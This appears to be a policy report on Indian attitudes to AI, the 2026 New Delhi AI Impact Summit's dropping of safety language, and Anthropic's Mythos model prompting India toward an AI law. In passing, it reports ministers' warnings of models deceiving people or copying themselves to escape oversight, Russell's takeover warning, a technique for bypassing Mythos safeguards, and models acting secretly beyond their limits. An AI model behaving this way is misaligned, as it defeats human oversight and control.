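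People were also unusually likely to answer this question. Only 6% had no answer about whether India could regulate AI, while nearly a third had no answer about the European Union and about a quarter couldn't or wouldn't say how AI made them feel.

The question asked about trust in "India", rather than in a ministry or a set of rules, so many people were probably expressing confidence in their country. Their answers about other countries fit this explanation. 64% trusted the United States to regulate AI and 27% trusted China, and it seems unlikely that so many people had compared the two countries' AI rules. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) found that trust in China, the United States and the EU as regulators closely followed people's general opinion of them. In most countries, supporters of the governing party also had more trust in their own country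 to regulate AI.

The research company Ipsos (2025) got a lower figure when it asked about the government, which 65% of its Indian respondents trusted to regulate AI responsibly. These respondents probably knew more about AI than Pew's, which might have made them more sceptical, but the different wording could also explain the gap.

"Excitement" is just as hard to interpret when respondents have only just heard a one-sentence definition of AI. A farmer who says that AI in daily life sounds exciting may be thinking of mobile phones, or of progress in general. The polling firm Gallup has faced this problem in preparing AI questions for more than 140 countries. Lau and Nugroho note in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question that is easy in one country could confuse people in another.

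Pew may also underestimate how many Indians have used AI. According to Telecomlive's *The AI tracker* (2025), most disadvantaged rural learners surveyed in five states didn't know what artificial intelligence was or how it worked, although they often chatted with AI tools on their phones. Someone who regularly uses a chatbot could therefore truthfully tell an interviewer that they had heard nothing about "artificial intelligence".

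### Why online surveys look different

One of the most quoted figures on Indian attitudes comes from a study by the accountancy firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne. It found that 76% of Indians were confident in AI, the highest level of trust among the countries compared, according to Daily Excelsior's *India leads global peers in AI trust*. But 78% were also concerned about its possible harms, and 60% said they had lost human contact because of AI. These answers are compatible, since people can rely on a technology and still worry about its risks.

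KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025) polled members of survey panels online between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. KPMG calls the panels representative, but people need internet access to join them, and about 38% of India's population doesn't actively use the internet.

An invented example shows how much a survey's result can depend on whom it reaches. Suppose a district has 1,000 adults, of whom 200 are city graduates who spend their days online. Of these 200, 160 say they trust AI. Of the other 800, only 240 say so, and most of the rest have no opinion. An online panel that reaches only the graduates will report 80% trust, while interviewers who ask the same question in every kind of household will report 40%, even though both count correctly.

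A larger online sample would only measure the graduates more precisely. Pollsters can adjust their results to match the district's mix of ages and sexes, but this won't solve the problem if a 40-year-old woman on the panel is a bank manager and most 40-year-old women in the district have never been online.

Online and urban samples don't always make Indians look more optimistic about AI. The research firm Forrester found that 45% of people in India's big cities thought AI posed a serious threat to society, compared with 36% in Australia and 28% in Singapore, according to Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety*. In Pew's 2025 survey, Australians were more worried than Indians, with 49% mainly concerned about AI compared with 19%. The surveys asked different questions and sampled different people. Forrester reported that 95% of its urban Indian respondents knew about AI, more than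 twice the share of Pew's national sample who had heard even a little about it.

People who know about AI can be both hopeful and worried about it. Indian surveys that reach them record more hope and more worry than national surveys, which record more people with no opinion.

### Three ways to measure excitement

The share of Indians who are "excited" about AI also depends on what else they can choose:

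| Survey | How people answered | Excited |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 | More excited, more concerned, or equally both | 16% |
| YouGov | Described their feelings, such as cautious, concerned, optimistic or excited | 30% |
| Ipsos, 2025 | Agreed that AI products "make me excited" | 65% |
| Ipsos, 2026 | Same statement | 79% |

The figure in YouGov's *AI's rise sparks more caution than optimism across 17 markets* was the highest of any market in the poll. Pew's figure would rise to 55% if it included people who were equally excited and concerned.

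Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so the same person can report both. Apeejay News' *65% Indians trust the government to regulate AI responsibly* reported that 66% of Ipsos's Indian respondents were nervous about AI in 2025, slightly more than were excited. In 2026, Ipsos found that 63% were nervous and 79% were excited, so at least 42% were both. Excitement had risen from 65%, a large increase for one year. This may reflect a real change, but Ipsos's results describe a fairly privileged part of the country. Ipsos (2026) calls the people in its India report "affluent" and "online consumers", and says that over 80% of them understand what AI is.

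International headlines have conflicted for similar reasons. In September 2026, five days after Pew reported that concern outweighed excitement almost everywhere, Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reported that optimism outweighed concern across 37 countries. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reported that more people had positive feelings about AI than negative ones in 34 of them. Pew lets people say they are equally excited and concerned, and many of the people Gallup counted as optimistic might choose that answer.

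### Young people and rural respondents

Young Indians know more about AI than older Indians and are more worried about its effect on jobs. In Pew's 2026 survey, 33% of adults under 35 expected fewer jobs, compared with 20% of those aged 50 and over. Older people aren't necessarily more optimistic, since fewer of them know much about AI, and in 2025 they were less likely to answer Pew's question about awareness.

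Only 19% of all Indians under 35 had heard a lot about AI, according to Pew's 2025 survey. Surveys of particular groups can suggest that young Indians are far more familiar with it. Open's *India's Gen Z, Millennials Lead Global Peers In AI Confidence At Workplace* reported a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which around 90% of young Indian professionals said they regularly use AI at work. Childlight's *Young Indians embrace AI innovation but want more safeguards for children* (2026) describes a poll of just over 400 internet users aged 18 to 24, in which 58% said AI was both a force for good and harmful, 38% thought it was mainly a force for good and 2% thought it was mainly harmful.

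Head Held High's *Insights into Bharat's AI Generation* (2026) surveyed 3,005 people aged 18 to 29 in small towns and "semi-rural pockets" and found that 91% knew of chatbots such as ChatGPT. The result may not hold for remote villages or for people over 30. The survey of rural learners found little understanding of AI, but the two findings are compatible because people can recognise a chatbot's name without understanding how it works. Neither survey shows what older farmers and agricultural labourers think, although they are among the people officials most often say AI will help.

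### IT workers

The closest evidence on IT workers comes from surveys of white-collar employees and job seekers in general. In 2024 the Indian Institute of Management in Ahmedabad surveyed more than 550 white-collar workers, and 60% feared losing jobs to AI, according to Counterview's *Majority white collar workers fear job loss as AI grows* (2024). Early- and mid-career employees were much more afraid than senior staff.

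A much larger survey by the job site Naukri, with over 60,000 job seekers in eight cities, found that only 33% feared AI job losses. In *Ctrl+Alt+Reboot*, Das Gupta (2025) reported that one in three people seeking a first job thought AI would create more jobs, while experienced professionals expected gains and losses to balance. Naukri's users come from many industries, so the survey's size doesn't make it more reliable for IT workers. Job seekers who are out of work also have less reason to fear losing a job.

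Both surveys are too old to show how software engineers felt after the layoffs at TCS or those at Oracle in 2026. Naukri published its results on 17 July 2025, ten days before TCS announced its cuts. The distress that unions describe may be widespread, but no survey here measures it.

City dwellers already feared for their own jobs in 2023, when MediaNews4U's *51 pc Indians fear AI replacing current job* reported that about half of the Indians in an Ipsos poll expected AI to replace their current job. Pew's figure in 2026 was lower, but Pew asked a national sample about jobs in the whole country, so the difference doesn't show that this fear has faded.

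### What can be said about "Indians"

The surveys suggest that Indians are less pessimistic about AI than people in most other countries. They show enthusiasm only among the urban and affluent Indians Ipsos describes, most of whom are also nervous about AI. The surveys don't show that the public is unconcerned about jobs, since more Indians expect job losses than gains.

Indians say in surveys that they trust their country to regulate AI, but that doesn't show whether they want an AI law. The KPMG and University of Melbourne study included questions on whether AI needs regulation and whether current laws are adequate, but its online panels leave out much of the country. Neither ministers who defended existing law nor campaigners who want a new one can use this evidence to claim the support of the whole public. In a 2025 Ipsos poll, 67% of Indian respondents wanted products and services to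 disclose their use of AI, below the 79% average across the 30 countries in the poll.

There is even less evidence on catastrophic risk. Forrester's "serious threat to society" could mean deepfakes, unemployment or something much worse, and none of the other results above deals with extinction or losing control of AI. Indian executives and columnists often set extinction warnings aside, but these results don't show whether the public does too.

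## Whether the 2026 summit moved attention away from safety

From 16 to 20 February 2026, the Indian government hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the fourth in a series of international meetings that Britain began in 2023 to discuss the dangers of frontier models. The New Delhi Declaration, the voluntary statement that governments endorsed there, doesn't contain the words "safety" or "risk". India went further than any earlier host in moving official attention away from severe harm, but much of that shift had already happened at the Paris summit a year earlier. People in Delhi still talked about safety, mostly in side sessions and interviews.

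### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The names of the summits changed from "safety" to "action" to "impact", and the texts changed with them. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, counted the references to AI safety in each main statement:

| Summit | Endorsed by | References to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
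| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | 0 |

At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, governments including those of India, China and the United States agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists deliberate misuse and models that people could not control as sources of that harm, and cybersecurity and biotechnology as the areas of greatest concern. Countries and companies also agreed that governments should test new models before release. Britain, the United States, Singapore and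 the EU then set up AI safety institutes.

India was among 27 countries whose ministers issued a statement on the second day of the Seoul summit, although Singh and colleagues list it as a notable absence. It had not joined the shorter declaration that ten national leaders and the EU made on the first day. The ministers' statement appears in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In it, the ministers recognised that a model might help terrorists make chemical or biological weapons, or might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

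France hosted that summit with India as co-chair. Before the meeting, Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft of the Paris statement dated 30 January 2025 and said it "barely mentions AI risks". The United States and Britain refused to sign the final version, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, complained of "hand-wringing about safety", while Britain thought the statement did too little about national security. Within days Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and that June the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute.

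### People, planet and progress

Indian officials started from the problem of economic growth. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, said in September 2025 that AI was probably the last chance for countries like India to "truly grow rich and prosperous before they grow old", the Atlantic Council reported. A government that believes this will worry more about missing out on AI than about building it too fast.

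The background note that IndiaAI issued before the summit set out the same concern. It described a widening gap between the few countries and companies that control AI and everyone else. It organised the meeting around three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven working themes, which it called "chakras":

- **Human capital:** skills, and help for workers whose jobs change.
- **Inclusion:** AI that works across languages, cultures and disabilities.
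- **Safe and trusted AI:** tools for checking and governing AI systems.
- **Resilience:** AI that uses less energy.
- **Science:** wider access to AI for research.
- **Democratising AI resources:** affordable chips, data and models.
- **Social good:** copying successful uses in fields such as health and farming.

According to the Carnegie Endowment, India and foreign co-chairs led a working group on each theme, and more than 100 countries took part. Safety was one of the seven themes, whereas it had been the reason for the Bletchley summit.

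India's plans also gave the theme a narrower meaning. IndiaAI's note treated safety largely as a problem of missing tools. Poorer countries often lack software for auditing an algorithm, detecting bias or testing a model before its release, and officials wanted to share these tools "rather than relying solely on regulatory instruments that may stifle innovation". This extends the techno-legal approach of India's own guidelines to the world. It makes some sense, since a country without auditors can't enforce a rule about audits. But software that finds bias in a lending model won't reveal whether a frontier model would deceive the people testing it, a danger that India's minister had recognised in Seoul. The general dangers named in the note's introduction were lost jobs, bias and energy use.

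The safety group held an official conclave at IIT Madras on 11 December 2025, where researchers, officials and campaigners were to discuss "technically reliable and socially safe" AI, according to *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (CeRAI, IIT Madras, 2025). The government was still calling the theme "Safe and Trusted AI" on 8 February 2026, in *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (Press Information Bureau, 2026).

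Two days later, officials in Brussels sent EU governments a revised draft of the declaration in which the heading was "Secure and Trusted AI". The draft, in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), matches the text that governments eventually endorsed except for a few corrections of grammar and spelling, so diplomats had settled the wording before the summit opened. The draft doesn't reveal who wanted the new heading. A project seems to have been renamed in the same way. Singh and colleagues report that the working group proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of testing tools for developing countries, while the declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons" with much the same purpose.

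### What the two declarations contain

India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) publishes the final New Delhi text. It differs from Bletchley's in what it leaves out and in how much space it gives to development:

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Severe risk | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" is possible, from misuse or loss of control | No mention |
| Testing | Frontier developers have a "particularly strong responsibility" and should use safety tests and evaluations | A voluntary collection of tools and benchmarks for anyone to use |
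| Access | A general wish to include more countries and bridge the digital divide | A section on affordable access, and a voluntary charter |
| Development | Support for policies that help developing countries build capacity | The main theme, with sections on growth, skills and social empowerment |
| Human rights | Mentioned three times | No mention |

In 2026 governments seem to have reused a sentence from Bletchley in a much weaker form. In 2023 they wrote that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of how to address them, was "especially urgent". In 2026 they wrote that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". Models had become far more capable in the two years between, so the 2023 wording fitted the facts of 2026 better.

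The New Delhi text also avoids binding its endorsers. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and in most sections the endorsers only "take note of" or "recognize" a project run by someone else.

The Bletchley text had already raised the concern for development, so it did not originate with India. Of the 28 countries that accepted the Bletchley wording on catastrophic harm, all except Nigeria and Türkiye also endorsed the New Delhi Declaration. They described their new plans as complementing existing initiatives, and no country withdrew the Bletchley warning. But a warning has less influence on officials once their governments stop repeating it, and the New Delhi text omits the thresholds planned in Seoul.

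### Why the number of endorsers varies

News reports and essays give at least five different totals for the declaration's endorsers, mainly because more countries joined after the summit. The government delayed publication by a day to collect more signatures, then announced 88 endorsers on 21 February. Ashwini Vaishnaw said these were 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit:88 Countries Endorse New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). The organisations are the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

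Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the total to 91 countries and organisations, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The copy in *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, has 89 names because it includes Bangladesh but not the other two. The foreign ministry has since added Colombia to its list, which now has 92 names, covering 90 countries and the two organisations. Some writers treat 92 as the number of countries and so count the organisations twice.

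### Did India change the direction or follow it?

Several observers credit India with changing the focus of the discussion. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), by researchers at the American think tank who attended the summit, describes a shift from safety as the organising idea towards diffusion and development. Singh and colleagues argue that India showed a developing country could set the terms of a major technology negotiation and win broad agreement to them. Nandan Nilekani's case for spreading AI widely, which he made on stage in Delhi, had in effect become the summit's theme.

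The government put up posters across the city saying that AI stood for "ALL INCLUSIVE", and the summit's motto was "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", according to Perrigo (2026) in *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, a report for the American magazine TIME. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI auditing start-up, meant it as praise when she told Perrigo that no credible Western summit would have had that motto.

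Others think the summit continued a change that governments had already begun. *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, describes a "continued official shift" away from frontier AI. References to safety fell by more than half between the Seoul and Paris summits, before India was host, which supports this view. But India shares some responsibility for that drop, because it co-chaired the Paris summit.

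The United States pushed in the same direction. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who led its delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." During the summit, the United States signed a separate declaration with India promising an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today (2026). It then endorsed the summit's main statement too, after refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement. Brookings suggests that Washington may accept international cooperation as long as it is voluntary.

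The long list of endorsers is weak evidence that other countries now share India's priorities, because governments have little reason to refuse a text that imposes no obligations and doesn't mention danger. Even on access to AI, the subject India cared about most, only 25 countries and organisations endorsed the voluntary charter that the declaration mentions. Britain's signature is harder to explain. Britain had rejected the Paris statement for neglecting national security, then accepted a text with less about danger, though the New Delhi declaration did refer to the security of AI systems.

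Paris and Washington had made it easy to drop the subject of catastrophic harm, but India also chose to drop it. India could have kept a sentence on the subject and risked publishing its statement without American support, as France had done, but it preferred to have more signatories.

### What the companies promised

The companies' pledges changed even more than the governments' did. In Seoul, 16 AI companies had agreed to assess the risks of their models, decide in advance what level of risk was intolerable, and not develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. In New Delhi, 13 companies made two much milder promises, to publish anonymous statistics about how people use their products and to improve how they test their models in neglected languages and cultures.

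The Indian signatories included Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. Both promises would be useful to India if the companies kept them. Usage statistics might help show how AI is affecting jobs in IT services, and better tests could expose models' weaknesses in Indian languages.

Companies made a specific promise in Seoul to publish safety plans, so critics can name those that broke it. The New Delhi pledges give nobody a similar way to hold a company to account over severe risks. Their defenders can point out that the stronger, earlier pledges achieved less than they seemed to. IAPS notes that several companies never published the plans they had promised in Seoul, and that outside testing has been uneven.

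### Safety outside the official text

Some attendees did not see the summit as a retreat. Ashley Casovan, who runs the AI Governance Center at IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, reported more talk of global cooperation and shared tools than expected. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, Casovan (2026) wrote that it "almost seemed like a shift back" to the first summit, held at Bletchley in Britain. The resemblance was in the willingness to cooperate, but the cooperation Casovan describes was about sharing resources and expertise so that countries could get the most value from AI, which was not the main purpose at Bletchley.

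Other events dealt directly with severe risk. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio presented the International AI Safety Report, a review by a large group of experts that covers tests for dangerous capabilities and when a developer should act on them. On 20 February Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is meant to prevent "both existential and systemic risks", according to the summary in Digital Watch's *How the EU's GPAI Code Shapes Safe and Trustworthy AI Governance* (2026). Researchers at other sessions discussed how hard it is to test models that get nearly full marks on existing tests.

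Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told AFP on the summit's second day that companies were in an arms race that could end with AI systems taking control and human civilisation becoming "collateral damage". Russell said it was a total dereliction of duty for governments to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Forster, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*).

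Russell said that the heads of the main AI companies would like to slow down, but that investors would fire any of them who did so alone, and that only governments could stop them all at once. He based this partly on private conversations that nobody else can check. But in September Dario Amodei called for slower progress and several rivals supported the idea, which gave Russell's account some public backing.

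Sam Altman told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, and suggested an international body for AI modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AI with general human abilities could arrive within five years. Both spoke on a day when organisers had restricted entry at short notice, apparently for security reasons, and the hall was more than half empty.

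Delegates in Delhi could have spent much of the week hearing warnings about catastrophic risk. But the speakers could not turn those warnings into commitments, because governments had finished their text before the speakers arrived.

### The criticism

Amnesty International was dissatisfied for a different reason. It is concerned about how governments already use AI, and had investigated facial recognition and welfare software in Telangana. In its *Global/India* (2026), senior director Erika Guevara Rosas said world leaders had praised India's technology while these problems were "papered over", and that people affected by AI and the groups that represent them had been "woefully absent from the start".

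Some critics had expected this. After the Paris summit, an article in The Wire listed harms from policing and welfare systems and said India's record made its turn as host a cause for concern. Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital rights group, also noted that human rights were missing from the Delhi summit's results. But the group saw value in the agreements that developing countries made with one another there, particularly during the visit of Brazil's president (Derechos Digitales, 2026).

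Amnesty's complaint covers the whole series of summits, which Guevara Rosas called "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at producing binding protection for rights. A return to the Bletchley agenda would therefore not satisfy Amnesty. It wants a ban on technologies incompatible with human rights and a real public say in decisions about the rest.

In *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, was more sympathetic but listed similar gaps. It said the declaration had no enforceable safety standards, no shared research plan, and no way to deal with bias, surveillance or lost jobs. The declaration also left out the UN's new scientific panel on AI and the intergovernmental talks due to begin in Geneva that July. This omission is odd because India wants poorer nations to have more influence, and every country has a seat at the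 UN.

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, saw the American signature itself as a bad sign, because she thought it showed that the agenda was "AI-industry approved". Russell was less critical, even though he had warned of extinction on Tuesday. After the declaration came out, he told AFP that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that governments should build binding ones on top of them.

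### Were the earlier summits any stronger?

DFRLab also offers the main defence of the outcome, which is that no earlier summit was designed to produce binding rules either. Earlier hosts aimed for practical results, such as Britain's safety institute and the charitable funding announced in Paris, and so did India. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists 12 documents, including a framework for the Trusted AI Commons, a guidance note on AI governance and a paper on child safety.

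This is a fair reply to anyone who says India weakened binding commitments, because there were none. But it doesn't explain why the declaration omits severe risk. Governments can describe a danger in a voluntary text, as they did at Bletchley, and officials can then use that text to justify hiring people to study the danger. Several countries created safety institutes this way.

A more pessimistic defence is that the declaration's wording hardly mattered. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told Perrigo that almost all frontier AI comes from the United States, with a little from China, so other governments can't force a global agreement. If so, a stronger text from Delhi wouldn't have restrained OpenAI. But the same would be true of the Bletchley text, and a declaration can also have effects at home. India could have used a sentence on severe risk to press for its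 own unfinished safety institute.

### What hosting changed

The clearest change was in who attended. Bletchley was a closed meeting, while India opened its summit to the public, which Krishnan described as a deliberate effort to give more people access to leading thinkers. Estimates of attendance vary widely. Brookings puts it at 300,000 and Singh and colleagues at about 600,000, while AFP reported tens of thousands. More governments also took part, and 64 of the 90 countries that endorsed the declaration had not been on the Bletchley list. But DFRLab found few workers' organisations or campaigners among the participants, so the summit did more to bring in new countries than to represent a wider range of interests.

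Developing countries got a serious hearing at the summit on languages, affordable chips and public services. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Fortune (2026) that away from the cameras there was "real hunger" for AI that was open-source and suited to local cultures. European delegates, shaken by Donald Trump's attempt to acquire Greenland, had begun to share India's worry about depending on American technology. Switzerland, which hosts the next summit in 2027, will find it hard to drop these subjects.

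The investment is harder to credit to the summit. Vaishnaw said on the second day that India expected more than $200 billion of AI investment over two years, but about $90 billion of that had been committed before the summit.

Within India, the summit served as a deadline. The farm advice service Bharat-VISTAAR, Sarvam's two largest models and the rules on labelling AI-made content all arrived during the summit week. The government wanted something to show its guests, and some of these might otherwise have taken longer.

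The summit did less to widen the Indian debate. Shares in outsourcing companies fell sharply around the time it opened, and Russell said that India's back-office jobs were ripe for replacement. Yet at the end of the week Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer, told Perrigo that she was "still waiting for discussions on job eliminations". The declaration offered voluntary principles for retraining, but it gave ministers nothing on severe risk to work from when Anthropic's Mythos model made the subject urgent in April.

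## How frontier models changed the government's position on an AI law

In December 2025 a minister told Parliament that India did not yet need an AI law covering every sector. On 23 October 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw said the risks now warranted one. Between those statements, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that finds software flaws faster than human experts can, and the Indian government spent months trying to protect its banks from such models and to get hold of one itself. Mythos best explains the timing of the change, but it isn't the whole explanation, because a parliamentary committee had recommended exploring an AI law in March, before Anthropic announced the model.

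### Why one model alarmed the government

Every large program contains mistakes, and some of them let an outsider read data or issue commands. The people who maintain the program can repair such a flaw once they know about it, but an attacker may find it first without their knowing. Finding serious flaws used to take skilled people a long time, which limited the number of capable attackers. Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears* (2026) reports that in seven weeks, Mythos found 2,000 such flaws that human experts had missed for decades.

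Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. Its Project Glasswing programme gave access to about 40 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to The Week's *From Nirmala Sitharaman to Ashwini Vaishnaw, why India is running scared* (2026). These organisations could repair their own software before attackers got similar tools. No Indian company took part. Indians would still benefit when Microsoft repaired Windows, but Microsoft had little reason to check the programs that Indian banks and public bodies had written for themselves.

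Many of those programs depend on shared systems. At November 2026 volumes, a one-hour UPI outage would hold up about 34 million payments on average. Banks also connect to one another through clearing systems, currency trading and stock markets, and a successful attack can spread quickly between them, according to ThePrint's *Govt forms panel under SBI chief Setty to assess Mythos-related risks* (2026). Many banks run old software that they can't easily switch off to repair, so they may remain exposed to a flaw for some time after learning of it. A breach of Aadhaar could do longer-lasting damage because people can't change stolen fingerprints the way they can change passwords.

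A shared system is also easier to repair, because the operator of UPI can fix a flaw once for everybody, whereas hundreds of separate payment networks would each need someone to notice it. India's arrangement makes a failure much larger, but not necessarily more likely. In April the authorities were worried about what might happen, but they said the banks' systems remained secure, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Triggers Bank Security Alarm, FM Sitharaman Steps In* (2026).

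### Sitharaman's meeting with the banks

On 23 April, finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman and Vaishnaw met the heads of India's commercial banks. Officials from the Reserve Bank, CERT-In and the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, also attended. Sitharaman called the threat "unprecedented", according to News On AIR's *Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman, IT Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw chair meeting* (2026). She told the banks to hire the best security specialists, report anything suspicious to CERT-In immediately, and set up a way to share warnings in real time.

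The next day, in Pune, she was more tentative. She said that little was known about Mythos yet and that very few people had tried it. She added that Indian banks had gone decades without a major security incident, but that the precautions behind that record "may not be sufficient" against newer threats. Her position was reasonable, since she had to prepare before she could test the model. But with so few people having tried Mythos, the word "unprecedented" rested largely on statements by Anthropic and its early partners, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in its model seeming powerful.

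Several outlets reported that the government had formed a panel under C. S. Setty, the chairman of the State Bank of India. Sitharaman said it was not a new committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *Indian banks must adopt versatile approach for AI threats* (2026). Setty also heads the Indian Banks' Association, which would lead its members in looking for weaknesses, reviewing their reliance on outside suppliers and deciding where to spend more. An association can coordinate banks but has little power to compel them. The Week complained that India had no safeguard if something went wrong, with the possible exception of the panel.

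The Reserve Bank had more power. In early June it gave banks and other firms it regulates until 30 June to assess the gaps in their defences against frontier AI and get their boards to approve the results, IAPP reported. On 24 June it published draft guidance on managing the risks of the models banks use, including AI systems bought from other companies. So about ten weeks after the April meeting, banks had met a compulsory deadline on frontier AI without a new law. This is the best evidence from 2026 for the government's old view that existing regulators could cope, at least where a strong regulator already supervised the industry.

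### Requests for access and local hosting

In April, the government opened talks with the United States about joining Project Glasswing, so that Indians could use Mythos to find flaws in their own systems. It also wanted Anthropic to run its Claude models on servers in India. Officials argued that banks, telecom companies and other critical services could not depend on AI hosted abroad, where foreign law applies. Outlook Business, citing the news site Moneycontrol, reported that Anthropic had given no assurance about hosting. OpenAI already let Indian customers store data in the country, but its models still processed that data overseas.

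The first request seemed to succeed quickly. Free Press Journal reported that in early June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the programme, including a few Indian public and private bodies that it did not name. Mythos had by then identified more than 10,000 critical flaws, according to Business Today (2026).

The same month, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't block only foreign nationals, so it shut both models down for everyone for almost three weeks, according to Lakshmi T (2026), in *Explained*. The company believed officials were reacting to a narrow technique for bypassing the models' safeguards. By 27 June the government had let it restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to IANS's *US govt clears limited access to Anthropic Mythos 5 AI model*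 (2026).

Local hosting would not have protected India from this order, which depended on users' nationality, not server location. Anthropic did meet part of the second request. By mid-August, customers could have Claude process their data inside India, on capacity rented from Amazon. Free Press Journal's *Claude Gets A Local Home In India* (2026) lists Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 as the available models, but not Mythos.

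CERT-In had to wait longest for access to Mythos. S. Krishnan of the IT ministry said on 13 July that India was still discussing it with Anthropic and American officials, and that US export restrictions were an obstacle. Meanwhile, CERT-In had set up a "war room" where it tested software with other models. These offered about 60–70% of Mythos's capabilities, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). The percentage is hard to interpret because capability has no standard unit. If the substitutes missed mainly the hardest flaws, only an attacker with a better model would find those flaws.

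By November CERT-In had access to Mythos. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026) reported that the agency was testing the model on limited data in an isolated environment, to avoid exposing sensitive information, and would expand the tests gradually if they proved useful. That caution is sensible, since a complete list of weaknesses in India's public systems would be valuable to an enemy. But it also means that the agency had only begun to use a tool that American companies had been using since April.

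Meanwhile, India was starting to rely on Anthropic in other ways. In September the company's India head said NPCI was building its AI platform on Claude, according to Mathrubhumi (2026). On 3 December Anthropic announced a lab in India to apply AI to public services and scientific research, and an executive said the first projects could include government portals (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic to set up India lab to apply AI to citizen services*, 2026).

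### "The time is getting right"

Vaishnaw gave the first clear sign of a change on 11 June, in an interview with the Press Trust of India. He said India needed a new law for AI because the world was "very different" from the one in which Parliament had passed the Information Technology Act in 2000. IAPP said this seemed to contradict the government's stated position, but thought the ministry might simply cover AI in its long-planned replacement for that Act.

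Krishnan went further at a cybersecurity event on 3 July. He told reporters that he and the minister had always said they would look at regulation when the time was right, and that "it appears that the time is getting right". According to Kumar's report, Krishnan said new rules under existing laws had been adequate for the first worries about AI, such as deepfakes and effects on labour, but newer threats might need an Act of their own. Six days later, he said the ministry would consult different groups and start drafting.

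While the government wanted a law on AI, he was also promoting the technology. Other ministries had sent in about 762 suggestions for using it since the February summit, according to IAPP, and the government hoped to use it in hundreds of public services.

On 8 October, at the launch of a World Bank report, Vaishnaw said he would ask his ministry for a consultation paper on AI regulation, and promised it within a month. He called safety "the most important point". He also listed deepfakes, cybersecurity, harm to users, psychological disorders, training for workers and making sure nobody was left behind, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

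He described a milder law than the announcement suggests. He said that industry "has to take the primary responsibility" for the risks, and that no law could regulate AI without technical tools. Aryan (2026) also reported in *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* that companies would have a significant role in implementing the rules. The voluntary guidelines of November 2025 also relied on companies and technical tools. A law based on the same ideas could add penalties, or it could put the existing arrangement into law with little change.

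Vaishnaw said more plainly at the NDTV World Summit in Delhi on 23 October that AI's risks now warranted a law and additional regulation. He also urged the countries with the three or four leading AI ecosystems to agree on principles for evaluating the technology. He now said only that the paper would come in the following weeks, and he didn't explain what had changed his mind, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

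The next morning, the Telugu daily Andhra Jyothy suggested an explanation by opening its report on the speech with worldwide concern about AI models that break the limits set for them and act in secret. It noted that the heads of AI companies were themselves asking governments for strict laws, then reported Vaishnaw's remark that AI must always stay under human control. The connection was the newspaper's, and Vaishnaw may not have had those incidents in mind.

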